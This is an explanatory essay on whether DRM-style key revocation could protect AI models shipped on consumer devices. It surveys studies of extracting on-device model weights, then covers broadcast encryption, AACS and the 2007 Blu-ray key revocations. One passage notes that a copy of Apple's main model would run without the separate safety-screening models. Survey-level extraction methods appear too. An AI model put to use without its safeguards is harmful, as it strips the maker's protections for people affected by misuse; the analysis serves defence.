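# Renewability, key revocation and the permanence of a leaked AI model

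## Models on consumer devices and the idea of renewable protection

Renewability is a protection system's ability to protect future releases after someone has broken it. The idea comes from film and television. A studio that sells films on disc has to put secret keys inside millions of players in people's homes, and eventually someone extracts some of those keys. When the system's designers learn that a particular player's keys have leaked, they prepare new discs so that those keys can't open them but every other player still can. This is called revocation, and the mathematics that lets one disc work on every player except a chosen few is called broadcast encryption. The compromised player can still open old discs, and pirated copies still play, but studios can accept this because they have new films to release.

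Makers of AI models now face a similar risk. Apple and Google install models of several gigabytes on their customers' own devices, and a customer with enough skill may be able to copy one. Whether the film industry's remedy would help depends a good deal on what is stored on the device and which loss the maker wants to prevent.

### Weights, and the models that ship now

Apple's *Core ML* documentation defines a model as the result of applying a learning algorithm to a set of training data. The model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a description of how to combine them with an input. The weights hold nearly everything the maker paid for. The software that runs them is ordinary by comparison, so anyone with the weights and suitable software can run the model on any machine with enough memory.

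An on-device model runs on the customer's own phone or computer, where its weights are stored. It works without a network connection, keeps personal data on the device and spares the maker the cost of servers. It also makes extraction possible, which means getting a usable copy of the weights off the device against the maker's wishes. Most large chatbots don't face this problem, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer only sends and receives text.

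In June 2026 Apple announced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), built in collaboration with Google. Two of the five models run on the customer's device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, which would leave no room for anything else in a phone's working memory. Apple therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage, where photos and apps are stored, and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. A small part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of "experts", groups of weights suited to the request. The system copies those into working memory and updates the selection periodically as it generates the answer. The other three models run on Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute, so the buyer of a phone never holds their weights.

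MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026) lists the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air as phones that run the larger model. The model also runs on Macs, where Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured it without opening any model files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. He found the experts in a single file of 4.95 gigabytes, with another 636 mebibytes of weights that stay loaded. That works out at roughly two bits per parameter, so Apple has compressed the model heavily enough for its 20 billion parameters to fit on a cheap memory stick.

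Google's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which the Chrome browser downloads to desktop computers. In May 2026 many people discovered it as a large unexplained file called weights.bin. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reported finding the file on a Mac at more than 4 gigabytes, while Android Authority gave a range of 3 to 4. Google then confirmed in a statement to Android Authority (*Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026) that the file was Gemini Nano and that Chrome had offered the model since 2024 for uses including scam detection. Not every copy of Chrome has it, and heise online's testers found nothing on their own machines (*Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome*). Installations differ because Chrome checks the hardware when a website or feature first calls for the model, then downloads a larger variant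 (4 billion parameters, for example), a smaller one (2 billion), or none at all, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025).

### From the developer to a running program

The path from maker to customer is easiest to follow in the encryption Apple offers outside developers through Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. Apple's 2020 presentation *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* explains each step.

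The developer first requests an encryption key, a short secret number that a program uses to scramble a file so that only someone with the key can unscramble it. Apple's servers generate the key, keep it and send a copy to the developer, whose tools use it to scramble the model while building the app. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* shows that this takes one added setting. The customer downloads the app with the scrambled model inside. When the app first loads the model, the phone's operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the phone, and Core ML decrypts the model for the app to use. The file in storage stays scrambled, and the readable version, in Apple's phrase, "only exists in memory". After that first load, the app can open the model without a connection.

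In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) identified the encryption as AES-128, a standard cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, too many for anyone to try. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, delivers the key and decrypts the model behind heavy obfuscation, and Pastuszak was unable to extract the key. Even without the key, he could feed the model his own inputs through the running app, which was authorized to use it, and read the predictions.

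That is a breach, but a limited one, because Pastuszak still needed the phone, the app and the key that Apple had delivered. A company that controls those things has at least some chance of withdrawing them, but someone who has taken the weights themselves needs none of the three.

Delivering keys from a server can also stop apps from working for honest customers. In July 2025, developers reported in the Apple forum thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that their released apps had suddenly stopped opening their own models because phones could not fetch the key. The fault cleared after about a day, and the developers suspected an outage at Apple. One team wrote that it had affected all of its users, which is odd if each phone fetches the key only once. Phones may contact the server more often than the 2020 description suggests, but nobody in the thread explained why every user was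 affected.

Apple does not apply this protection everywhere. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counts 1,137 Core ML artifacts with unencrypted weights that ship with Apple's own systems across six platforms. Apple now directs developers with up-to-date neural networks to a newer framework, Core AI. Its documentation lists no page on model encryption, although the Core ML documentation still lists one.

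### Why the device must hold the secret

People normally use encryption so that two parties who trust each other can keep out a third. With an on-device model, the phone's owner is both the second party and the third, because the owner is a customer who must be able to run the model and also the one person in a position to copy it.

The maker cannot leave the weights encrypted while the model runs. To produce each word of an answer, the processor multiplies its input by the weights, and it needs their actual values to get a correct result. The phone therefore holds the encrypted file and its key, and then the decrypted weights, while the owner is free to take the phone apart. Film players have the same weakness, since they have to show the picture. A maker can make the decrypted weights very hard to observe, but they must be present at some point if the computation takes place on the phone.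 *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, explains that encrypting an app's model protects it from someone who only inspects the stored file, but decrypting it at run time exposes it to someone who monitors the app as it runs.

The most serious attempt to hide that moment is the trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the device's owner. It helps only if the whole calculation fits inside. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveyed Android apps with on-device models and found that 54% sped up their calculations with the graphics processor, which the trusted part of a phone could not easily reach. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described model theft as unsolvable in theory without system-level protection of this kind, and found little of it in mobile products. Apple's larger model does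 its arithmetic on a separate accelerator, the Neural Engine, according to Simon, so any such protection would have to cover that chip as well.

### How often extraction has succeeded

Sun and colleagues made the first large count of Android apps that protect their machine-learning models. They collected 46,753 popular apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and used a program to search each one for machine-learning software and model files. The program judged whether a file was encrypted by how random its bytes looked, because an encrypted file is almost perfectly random while an unencrypted model has patterns. They found 1,468 apps with on-device models. Of these, 602 (41%) had no encryption on their models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could get them. The share of apps that protected their models was 26% on Google Play and 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

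The researchers attacked the encrypted models in a deliberately simple way, by running apps on their own phones and searching memory for the decrypted model. Of the 82 models they analysed, they could get only 29 to run. The others often failed because the app required something the researchers didn't have, such as a loan app that demanded a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. They extracted 18 of the 29, or 62% (the paper says 66%). This rate is a poor estimate for encrypted apps in general, because the team chose many of its targets for their popularity. The other 11 models weren't necessarily safe, since a better tool might have extracted them.

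The 18 models were used in 347 apps, because specialist vendors sell the same model to many customers. One model for checking faces appeared in 81 apps. Once someone extracts such a model from one customer's app, the vendor can no longer keep it secret by protecting it in the others.

Huang and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 while building a tool that marks models with a hidden signature. They crawled 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 that carried models in Google's TensorFlow Lite format. Those apps held 1,345 plaintext models and 21 encrypted ones. The researchers extracted every plaintext model and 19 of the encrypted ones (90.48%), while the 2020 method extracted only 7 of the same 21. Twenty-one models are too few for a reliable percentage, and the sample covers one store and one format, so it is hard to compare directly with the 2020 counts. Still, attackers' tools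 clearly improved in those five years, and fewer than 2 in 100 of the models had any encryption.

Some attackers, like Pastuszak, use a model without copying it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes a tool called DeMistify that automatically writes scripts to run a model through the app's own code, which helps it get around licence checks. Its developers used it to run the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 leading apps (82.73%).

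All this evidence comes from models in apps, most of them small. In the 2025 sample, most were under 30 megabytes, and the largest that Sun and colleagues extracted was about 20. Apple's expert file is some 250 times that size and belongs to the operating system, so these success rates don't carry over to it directly. The reason for the successes still applies, because the chip that runs the large model must also be able to read it.

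### Two different losses

*SoK* identifies two aims of thieves, intellectual property theft and "downstream misuse". A measure that helps the maker with one may do nothing about the other.

The first is commercial, in that the maker loses exclusive use of something it paid to build. Sun and colleagues reported that Face++, a Chinese vendor of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that let an app run its models without checking in online. They estimated that developing a comparable model in-house would have cost about $772,000, nearly all of it a year's salary for five engineers. Those are list prices and guesses from 2020, for models tiny by present standards, but the kind of loss is the same now. A rival with a leaked copy saves that money and undercuts the maker. The damage fades because customers want the current model and an old copy is worth less each year.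 The maker can also find and sue a rival that sells products openly.

Misuse of a stolen model mostly harms people other than its owner. In the 2020 sample, 872 apps used liveness detection, a check that the camera is looking at a living person rather than a photograph, and more than 100 banking and loan apps relied on models stored on the phone. A thief who has the model can test fake faces against it in private until one passes, then apply for a loan in somebody else's name. The victim's loss doesn't depend on the model's market price. Replacing the model can help, because the thief needs a copy of the check the bank is currently running. However, a fake that fooled the old version may also fool the new one.

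A general language model is a harder case, because someone who holds a copy wants the model's abilities, for example to write fraudulent messages, and does not need the maker's current version. The copy may also lack the maker's safeguards. On the Mac that Simon examined, two safety models of 300 million parameters each ran in a separate process from Apple's main model and, judging by their names, screened the requests. Someone who copied only the main model's weights would not get that screening. A new version from Apple would not alter the copy, and its holder has no customers to lose to a better product. How much harm the copy adds depends on what the same person could already do with an open-weight model, one whose weights the maker has published.

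## How a media system shuts out a compromised device

A studio that releases a film on disc presses the same data onto every copy and cannot control which player reads it. The disc has to work on millions of players from many manufacturers, some built years before the film. To revoke one player, the studio has to prepare data that every player except that one can use.

A disc player may never go online, so the system can't rely on a server to refuse permission to a compromised player. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002), the work behind the protection on Blu-ray discs, assumes that a player cannot store new information after it leaves the factory. The player's behavior can depend only on the keys its manufacturer installed and the disc it is playing, so each new disc must carry the current record of which players to shut out.

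An excluded player must be unable to compute the film's key, however its owner modifies the player. A plain blacklist on the disc would not be enough, since whoever controls a player can alter it to ignore the list.

### Why DVDs could not do it

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which has protected DVDs since 1996, came close to being able to shut out a compromised device. *A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (Sui, 2008) describes how it works. The system has 409 player keys, and each manufacturer receives its own selection of them to build into its players. A hidden area of every disc holds that disc's key encrypted 409 times, once under each player key. A player uses one of its own keys to decrypt the disc key, which it needs to decrypt the film.

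To shut out a player, the studio could leave the matching entries off its next disc, but many other players would need those entries too. According to *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), a comparison of two disc-protection systems by the security consultancy Independent Security Evaluators, every player of a given model had the same keys. If 100 million players had shared the 409 keys evenly, with one key each, each key would have been in about 245,000 players. Players actually held several keys, but the studio would have to drop all the keys in the compromised player, so every other player of that model would stop opening new discs too.

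So CSS made it possible to identify the manufacturer whose keys had leaked, which Sui gives as the reason for the separate selections. But the studios could not blacklist those keys without cutting off that manufacturer's customers. *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a 2005 blog post from Princeton University's technology-policy centre (CITP), called blacklisting in CSS "essentially useless" for this reason.

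The keys were also only 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possibilities. That is few enough for a computer to try them all, so CSS would have been weak even if every player had used a different key.

### Broadcast encryption

Fiat and Naor's *Broadcast Encryption* (1993) named the general problem and gave it its first formal treatment. A centre gives keys to a large set of users in advance. Later it must send one message that only a chosen group can read, and the group may be different each time. The message can be short, because a studio encrypts the film once under a random key and then only has to get that key to the right players.

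Fiat and Naor began with two obvious solutions. In the first, the centre gives every user a separate key and encrypts the message separately for each permitted user. For 100 million players and a 16-byte film key, that takes 1.6 gigabytes of every disc. In the second, the centre creates a key for every possible group of users and gives each user the keys of all the groups they belong to. The disc then needs only one entry, but the number of keys each player must store rises from 128 with eight players to about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> with a hundred, which is more than any player could hold.

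In their own construction, the centre makes a key for each player and gives it to every *other* player. To exclude player 1, it encrypts the message under the key that only player 1 lacks. To exclude players 1 and 5, it combines the two corresponding keys so that a reader needs both. Player 1 lacks one and player 5 lacks the other, so neither can read the message alone. But each has the key the other lacks, so their owners can read the message if they pool their keys.

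Fiat and Naor therefore rated each scheme by *k*, the number of excluded users who could pool their keys and still fail to decrypt the broadcast. They built schemes with a higher *k* by combining many copies of the simple one. In the main scheme, the number of keys each user stores grows in proportion to *k* log *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of users, and the number of messages the centre sends grows with *k*<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> *k* log *n*. Neither number depends on the size of the permitted group, which was an advance, but the designer has to choose *k* at the start. A later paper, *Symmetric-Key Broadcast Encryption*, points out that such a system needs enough keys and messages for the largest number of revocations it might have to make, even while it has revoked almost nobody. A consortium launching a disc format has no good way to guess how many players attackers will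 break over the next twenty years.

### Two methods that use a tree

In 2001 Naor and colleagues published two methods that do not require such a guess. Both can revoke any number of devices, and the owners of revoked devices cannot recover the film key even if they all pool their keys. In both, the centre divides the unrevoked devices into groups and encrypts the film key once for each group. The methods differ in which groups the centre can use.

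Both arrange the devices as the leaves at the bottom of a binary tree. A tree of eight devices joins them into pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8), then fours (1–4 and 5–8), then the full set at the top, or root.

In the *complete subtree* method, the groups are these branches. Each branch has its own random key, and a device stores the keys of all the branches it sits on. Device 1 stores four keys, its own and those for 1–2, 1–4 and 1–8. With *N* devices, each device stores log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1 keys.

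If nobody is revoked, the disc needs one entry, encrypted under the key that all eight devices share. If device 1 leaks, all four of its keys are unsafe, so the centre has to reach the other seven devices with keys that device 1 doesn't hold. It uses the keys for device 2, for devices 3–4 and for devices 5–8, which makes three entries. If device 5 leaks as well, the key for devices 5–8 is also unsafe, and the disc needs four entries, under the keys for device 2, devices 3–4, device 6 and devices 7–8.

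In a tree with *N* places, the path from a revoked device up to the root has log<sub>2</sub> *N* steps, and each step has one side branch that needs an entry. When *r* devices are revoked, their paths merge towards the top, so they need at most *r* log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*r*) entries in total. This is manageable for a few revocations, but in a system with two billion places, the first one already takes 31 entries.

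The *subset difference* method needs far fewer entries because each of its groups is a branch minus a smaller branch inside it. To revoke device 1, the centre uses one entry, the group "all eight except device 1". To revoke devices 1 and 5, it uses two entries, "1–4 except 1" and "5–8 except 5".

The list isn't always that short. Revoking devices 1 and 3 takes three entries (device 2, device 4 and 5–8), as many as in the complete subtree method. Three is the most that two revocations can need, since the limit for *r* revocations is 2*r* − 1. The proof works up the tree from the revoked devices, joining two branches at a time. Each join adds at most two groups to the list and leaves one fewer branch. After *r* − 1 joins, one branch is left, which may need one last group, so the total is at most 2(*r* − 1) + 1. For devices revoked at random, Naor and colleagues proved that the average is at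 most about 1.38 entries per revocation, and in their simulations it was closer to 1.25.

Revoking neighbouring devices takes even fewer entries. Devices 1 and 2 together need only one, "all eight except 1–2". If a manufacturer's products sit next to each other in the tree, the centre can revoke an entire product line with about as many entries as it needs to revoke one player.

### How a device stores so many keys

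However, a device belongs to many more groups when the groups can have holes. It belongs to 17 groups in a tree of eight devices, and to roughly 8.6 billion in a tree with 2<sup>31</sup> (about two billion) places. No player could store a key for each group in the larger tree.

Naor and colleagues solved this by having the player calculate most of its keys when it needs them. For groups of the form "all eight except something", the centre picks a random number, called a label, for the root. A one-way function, which is easy to run forwards and infeasible to reverse, turns that label into a label for the left branch, a label for the right branch and a key. The centre repeats this with each new label down to the leaves. The key from device 1's leaf is the one for "all eight except device 1".

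Anyone with the label of a branch can work out every label and key below it, but nothing above it. So the centre gives device 1 the labels of the branches that hang off its own path: device 2, devices 3–4 and devices 5–8. From these it can compute the key at every leaf but its own, which it could compute only by running the function backwards. The key at device 1's leaf is the one for "all eight except device 1". Device 3 receives the label for devices 1–2, among others, and can get that key with two runs of the function, one to reach device 1's leaf and one to produce the key there.

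This resembles a trick that Fiat and Naor had used to shrink their simplest scheme. On its own it would have the same weakness, because devices 1 and 5 could again supply each other's missing keys, so Naor and colleagues gave every branch a separate set of labels starting from a new random number. When the centre revokes both devices, it uses "1–4 except 1" and "5–8 except 5". Device 5 has no labels from branch 1–4's set, so it cannot supply the key that device 1 is missing.

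The extra sets take some storage on each device. A device in an eight-device tree stores three labels for the whole tree, two for its branch of four and one for its pair. It also stores one key for discs that revoke no devices, for a total of seven values. In a tree of *N* devices, each device stores ½(log<sub>2</sub> *N*)<sup>2</sup> + ½ log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1 values.

| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
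|---|---|---|
| Keys stored in each of 8 devices | 4 | 7 |
| Keys stored in each of 2<sup>31</sup> devices | 32 | 497 |
| Entries on the disc to revoke device 1 of 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Entries to revoke devices 1 and 5 of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Entries to revoke 10,000 of 2<sup>31</sup> devices | at most about 177,000 | at most 19,999 (about 12,500 on average) |

Subset difference is the better choice for discs. Its 497 keys, at 16 bytes each, take up about 8 kilobytes in the player, and the manufacturer pays for that storage once, whereas every disc has to carry the entries.

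Naor and colleagues also compared subset difference with CPRM, the system then in use on DVD Audio discs. CPRM keeps its keys in a large table and gives each player one key from every column. To revoke a player, the disc's maker stops using all the keys in that player. Other players share some of those keys but usually have at least one usable key left. As revocations accumulate, a player that hasn't been revoked may run out of usable keys, so the licensor eventually has to stop revoking. The researchers calculated that, in the 3 megabytes DVD Audio reserves for this data, CPRM could revoke about 10,000 devices and subset difference 250,000. Part of the advantage came from revoking neighbouring devices together. *Complete tree subset difference broadcast encryption scheme and its analysis* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2012) described subset difference as the most popular broadcast encryption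 scheme and extended it to numbers of users that are not powers of two.

### From the device keys to the film

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) put subset difference into people's homes. Eight companies, among them Sony, Disney, Microsoft and IBM, developed it for Blu-ray and for the rival format HD DVD, and they license it through a body called AACS LA. Two of its specifications, AACS LA's *Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) and AACS LA's *Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012), set out the route from a player's keys to the picture:

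1. **Device keys.** AACS LA supplies the manufacturer with 253 secret keys of 128 bits for each player. These are the labels of the subset difference method. The player also has a 31-bit number that marks its place in the tree.
2. **Media key block.** The player reads this block of data from the disc and searches it for a group that includes its own place. Each group takes up 21 bytes: 5 to identify the branch and its hole, and 16 for an encrypted key.
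3. **Processing key.** The player picks the device key that lies above the hole and runs the one-way function down the tree until it arrives there. The result is the processing key for that group.
4. **Media key.** With the processing key, the player decrypts the group's 16 bytes and gets the media key. Players in different groups use different processing keys, but they all arrive at the same media key.
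5. **Volume key.** The player combines the media key with the volume ID, a number stored on the disc in a way that consumer recorders cannot reproduce. Someone who copies all the ordinary data onto a blank disc therefore gets a disc that won't play.
6. **Title key.** The volume key decrypts the title key, which the disc factory chose at random.
7. **Film.** The title key decrypts the film.

AACS also has sequence keys, which give different players different variants of the media key and so help identify a player that leaks. Revocation takes place entirely in steps 2 to 4. When AACS LA revokes a player, it issues a new media key block with a higher version number, and disc factories put the new block on later releases.

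A revoked player finds no group on the disc that includes it. AACS LA requires the player to treat this as revocation, and suggests that it might display a diagnostic code for a service technician. The protection holds even if someone modifies the player to ignore this requirement, because the player still can't compute the processing key for any group on the disc.

The figure of 253 keys is puzzling because a 31-bit number gives 2,147,483,648 places, and a tree that size requires 497 keys in each player. The method requires 253 keys for a tree of 22 levels (the sum of the numbers from 1 to 22), leaving out the key for discs that revoke nobody. But a tree of 22 levels has only about 4.2 million places, too few for every Blu-ray player to have its own. A speaker from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ran into the same question when preparing a talk for the hackers'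 congress CCC in 2007. The slides give 2<sup>31</sup> as Lotspiech's figure for the number of devices, followed by "maybe 2<sup>22</sup> for now?" Both numbers would fit if AACS LA split the two billion places among 512 separate trees of 22 levels, which would require at least 512 entries (about 11 kilobytes) on every disc. This is a guess, since neither specification describes such a split.

A disc has ample room for revocations. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 entries, or about 27 bytes, per revoked device. A million scattered revocations would take up 27 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc.

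### What revocation leaves alone

A revoked player can still open old discs because each disc keeps its original media key block, which nobody can change once the disc has shipped. As CITP noted, each new set of keys that attackers extract from a player also opens all the discs that already exist.

A pirated copy is an ordinary video file, and software can play it without checking for a media key block. An attacker can also share the title keys instead of the film. Independent Security Evaluators pointed out that these keys are tiny and much easier to pass around, and a published title key decrypts every copy of the disc that the factory encrypted with it.

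AACS can also revoke a title by including it in a list, carried on newer discs, of titles that players must refuse. This is meant to stop factories from selling pirated duplicates, but it also blocks legitimate copies, so Independent Security Evaluators advised using it only in extreme circumstances. It also has no effect on a decrypted file.

Naor and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wanted to stop pirates from using the legal channel, so that anyone distributing illegal copies would have to set up their own. Their example was cable television, where pirates would have to build a separate cable network. That would be a serious obstacle, but by 2005 film pirates could use the internet instead. CITP predicted that AACS would give the industry control over who could make players but do little about file sharing.

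Revocation still gives a studio time at the start of a film's life. Independent Security Evaluators wrote that piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after release. If a new disc shuts out all the keys that attackers have, and they need a month to extract another set, the studio can sell the film through its most valuable weeks, and breaking the disc's protection after that matters much less.

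### The conditions for it to work

AACS can revoke one device without disabling others only if no other device shares its keys. AACS LA writes that its system can revoke devices "without danger of collateral damage to innocent devices", and the mathematics does allow this. But its specifications also allow several products to have the same set of device keys, on terms set out in the licence. If manufacturers do this, revoking one player disables all the others that share its keys. Revoking a DVD player would have had the same effect on a larger scale.

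The licensor also has to find out which device to revoke. CITP distinguished a company that sells unlicensed players built on stolen keys from a person who extracts the keys from one player and uses them at home to copy films. The company is easy to deal with, because AACS LA can buy one of its players, work out which keys it contains and revoke them, after which new discs won't play on the company's players. The home copier gives AACS LA nothing to examine and can continue indefinitely.

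Even a published key may not identify the player it came from. A reader commenting on the CITP post noted that instead of a player's own device keys, pirates could publish a later key in the chain that many players share. In the eight-device example, after device 1 has been revoked, the other seven all compute the same processing key. If that key appears on the internet, the licensor learns only that one of seven players leaked it. The post's author replied that studios could divide the players into more groups than necessary, and vary the groups from disc to disc, so that each published key would narrow the search. This uses extra disc space, and identifying the player takes several releases.

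Independent Security Evaluators added that breaking each further device must remain rare or costly, a condition that is harder to meet. The first break of a player model may take months of skilled work and expensive equipment. But players of one model are built alike, so the attacker can often repeat the method on another unit in much less time. An attacker who wants money will do so whenever it is profitable, and one with other motives will probably publish the method. After that, an attacker whose keys are revoked just buys another player and repeats the method, while AACS LA has to discover the new keys, issue a new block and wait for the factories to use it.

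The obvious answer is to revoke the whole model. With subset difference, this can be as efficient as revoking a single player if the players are grouped together in the tree. But blameless households would find that their players no longer open new films, and the manufacturer would have to deal with them. Independent Security Evaluators thought this might make the measure financially infeasible. Some in the industry hoped to avoid the situation by binding manufacturers to strict rules on protecting keys, but the firm called that "dangerously insufficient", since a single weak model from any manufacturer would be enough to cause it.

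The consultants' report evaluated a product meant to fill this gap, Self-Protecting Digital Content from the company Cryptography Research, and favoured it. Their argument against relying on revocation alone doesn't depend on the product's merits. Each disc would carry its own small program, which the player would run before and during the film. If attackers had broken a particular player model, the program on the next disc could test whether it was running on a genuine player of that model, install a repair, or lower the picture quality. Attackers would have to take apart a new program for every film. The consultants conceded that any one program would give only temporary protection, and that an attacker who could imitate a genuine player perfectly in software would get past every program.

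AACS also requires stand-alone players that don't receive regular updates to use an additional value from the disc when they calculate the media key. According to AACS LA, this prevents keys from such a player from working directly in a different type of device. Computer drives do not read the value, according to the CCC slides, so someone who extracts keys from a living-room player can't immediately use them in copying software on a PC.

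Players that do receive updates, mostly computer programs, are easier to attack but also much easier to replace. AACS LA calls this replacement proactive renewal, and notes that old versions of such players are commonly revoked. The customer downloads a new version with new keys, ideally noticing only a short delay, and can then play the film. This lets AACS LA shut out an entire generation of a software player without leaving its owners unable to play new discs, which it could never do with a standalone player. Keys taken from the old version no longer open new discs, so an attacker has to start again on the new version.

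## What happened when media keys were revoked

AACS LA first had to replace compromised software players in the spring of 2007, when Blu-ray and HD DVD had been on sale for about a year. The revocation stopped the leaked keys from opening new discs, but a program that could copy those discs came out five days before the discs were released.

### From the first leak to the new discs

At the end of 2006 a hacker known as Muslix64 began recovering the keys of individual discs. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *More AACS Cracking*, called this cumbersome, since each disc needed separate work. Then in February 2007 Arnezami, another member of the Doom9 forum, published a processing key, an intermediate value that many players compute to derive a disc's media key. It worked on every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc then on sale. By April hackers had unlocked more than 100 films on HD DVD and well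 over 50 on Blu-ray, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007).

The keys came from programs that play discs on a PC. One was WinDVD, from Corel's subsidiary InterVideo, and hackers said they had also broken CyberLink's PowerDVD. According to *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (Freedom to Tinker, 2007), AACS LA apparently required the programs' makers to offer customers new versions with new keys before any disc blocked the old ones.

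New keys alone would have achieved little, because the attackers could have extracted them by repeating their earlier analysis. The software makers also had to restructure their code so that attackers would need to start again. The blog attributed the months of delay to this work and reported that studios had postponed some releases until it was done. One of the blog's readers disagreed, arguing that commercial tools made the software work easy and that coordinating studios, software makers, disc factories and AACS LA was the slow part.

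On 6 April AACS LA announced that it was expiring the keys and that customers could get new ones through an online update. The same day, Corel told WinDVD users that they had to install the update. Freedom to Tinker guessed that attackers would have keys from the rebuilt software within about three weeks.

The first discs to revoke the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007, and customers who got copies early confirmed that the old keys failed on them. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sells copying software, released a test version of its program AnyDVD HD that worked on the new discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported a demonstration on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy.

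SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player some time before and kept it secret, according to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*. It switched to that key once the discs had blocked all the others, though nobody outside the company knew for certain. The Los Angeles Times' *More DRM woes for Hollywood* (2007) counted this as the fourth program or device to have its keys extracted, after two software players and the HD DVD drive for Microsoft's Xbox 360, and noted that SlySoft had worked in private while the earlier attackers had mostly collaborated on a public forum. The count may be one too high, because Freedom to Tinker readers who had followed the Xbox work pointed out that it exposed the volume ID, a number on the disc that consumer recorders can't reproduce, and that an attacker would still need a player's keys.

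### Ninety days' notice and a spare key

Richard Doherty of Microsoft, who was closely involved with AACS LA, said that the organisation could revoke keys overnight. But its licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days to repair a player and get the repair to customers, he explained in an interview reported in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007). The first key from a player had appeared on the internet in late February, so the notice period accounts for nearly all of the three-month wait until 22 May.

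An attacker can take advantage of this delay because a key is only at risk once somebody uses it. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* (2007) described the attacker's choice in January, before any player key had leaked. Someone who has broken a player can use its keys to release films at any time, but doing so lets the authority identify and blacklist the player. The attacker therefore does better to use one key at a time and hold the others back. If each revocation takes 90 days, three secret keys will let the attacker decrypt new discs for about nine months while looking for a fourth.

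A shorter notice period would have helped only partly. Freedom to Tinker estimated that preparing discs and shipping them to shops would still take at least several weeks.

The blog's model of the contest depends on the average time attackers need to break another player. In *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, posted to a cryptographers' mailing list, Markowitz (2007) asked what would become of the model now that this time was apparently negative. It only appeared negative because SlySoft had presumably put the usual effort into breaking its spare player while the authority was revoking the others.

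AACS LA could at least find out which key SlySoft was using. A reader of the blog suggested a way to do it without taking the program apart. The authority would make a test disc that only half of all players can open, then try AnyDVD on it to learn which half contains the program's key. By halving the remaining group each time, it could find one player among two billion with 31 discs. It would then have to give another 90 days' notice before acting on the result.

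SlySoft had a problem similar to the studios', because its program, AnyDVD, put valuable secrets on customers' computers, where a competitor could extract them. Readers of Freedom to Tinker's *Slysoft Commercializes Next-Gen DVD Circumvention* reported that newer versions of AnyDVD contacted SlySoft over the internet once for each newer disc to fetch the information they needed. If they were right, SlySoft had decided to keep its secrets on a server.

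The same post described the industry as "stuck on a treadmill". By then Hollywood had released four generations of discs, changing the keys every 90 days, and popular copying programs could decrypt all of them. The fourth generation included *Transformers* on HD DVD and the *Spider-Man* films on Blu-ray. According to CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*, SlySoft announced that it had bypassed that generation's protection too, and boasted that AACS LA had named it public enemy number one.

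### What it cost honest customers

Everyone who used WinDVD or PowerDVD had to update, including people who only watched discs they had bought. The Los Angeles Times called revocation "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and the EFF repeated the criticism. WinDVD users had about three months to update. After that, inserting a new disc would permanently disable the old version, even for films the customer already owned.

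Revocation alone would not have stopped the old program from playing old discs, because a revoked player's keys still open them. The new disc also carried instructions for the old program to stop playing. An honest customer's copy would follow them, but an attacker could use the keys in other software. In late May, a WinDVD owner who had missed the update could therefore lose access to a whole collection of films, while someone with the latest AnyDVD could copy the new releases.

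The damage was limited because the compromised players were software that customers could replace for free. Stand-alone players from Toshiba and Sony needed no change, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007). CDRinfo reported that Michael Ayers, the chairman of AACS LA, said each hardware player had its own set of keys. The public heard little about this. One reader of Freedom to Tinker found a slip of paper inside a Blu-ray edition of the BBC's *Planet Earth* advising, with no mention of keys, that the player might need an update "to ensure the best possible viewing experience".

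### What other systems could replace

AACS could recover from a leaked player key because the key belonged to something replaceable. Recovery also depended heavily on whether what held the key could be replaced in three other kinds of protection: the smart cards in satellite receivers, the HDCP encryption on the cable between a player and a television, and PlayReady, Microsoft's system for streamed video.

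| | What got out | What the operator could replace | Time to respond | Effect on honest customers | Did new releases regain protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACS, 2007 | Keys from software players | The programs and their keys | About three months | All users of the affected programs had to update | The leaked keys stopped working, but copying continued |
| Satellite television | Secrets from smart cards | The cards | Months or more | Every subscriber needed a new card | Yes, until someone broke the new card |
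| HDCP, 2010 | The master key | Nothing within that version | No technical response | Little | No |
| PlayReady at Canal+, 2022–2024 | The certificate of a set-top box | The certificate | Two years | None known | No |
| PlayReady, 2025 | A list of device certificates | Certificates and customer accounts | Takedown within weeks | None known | Unclear |

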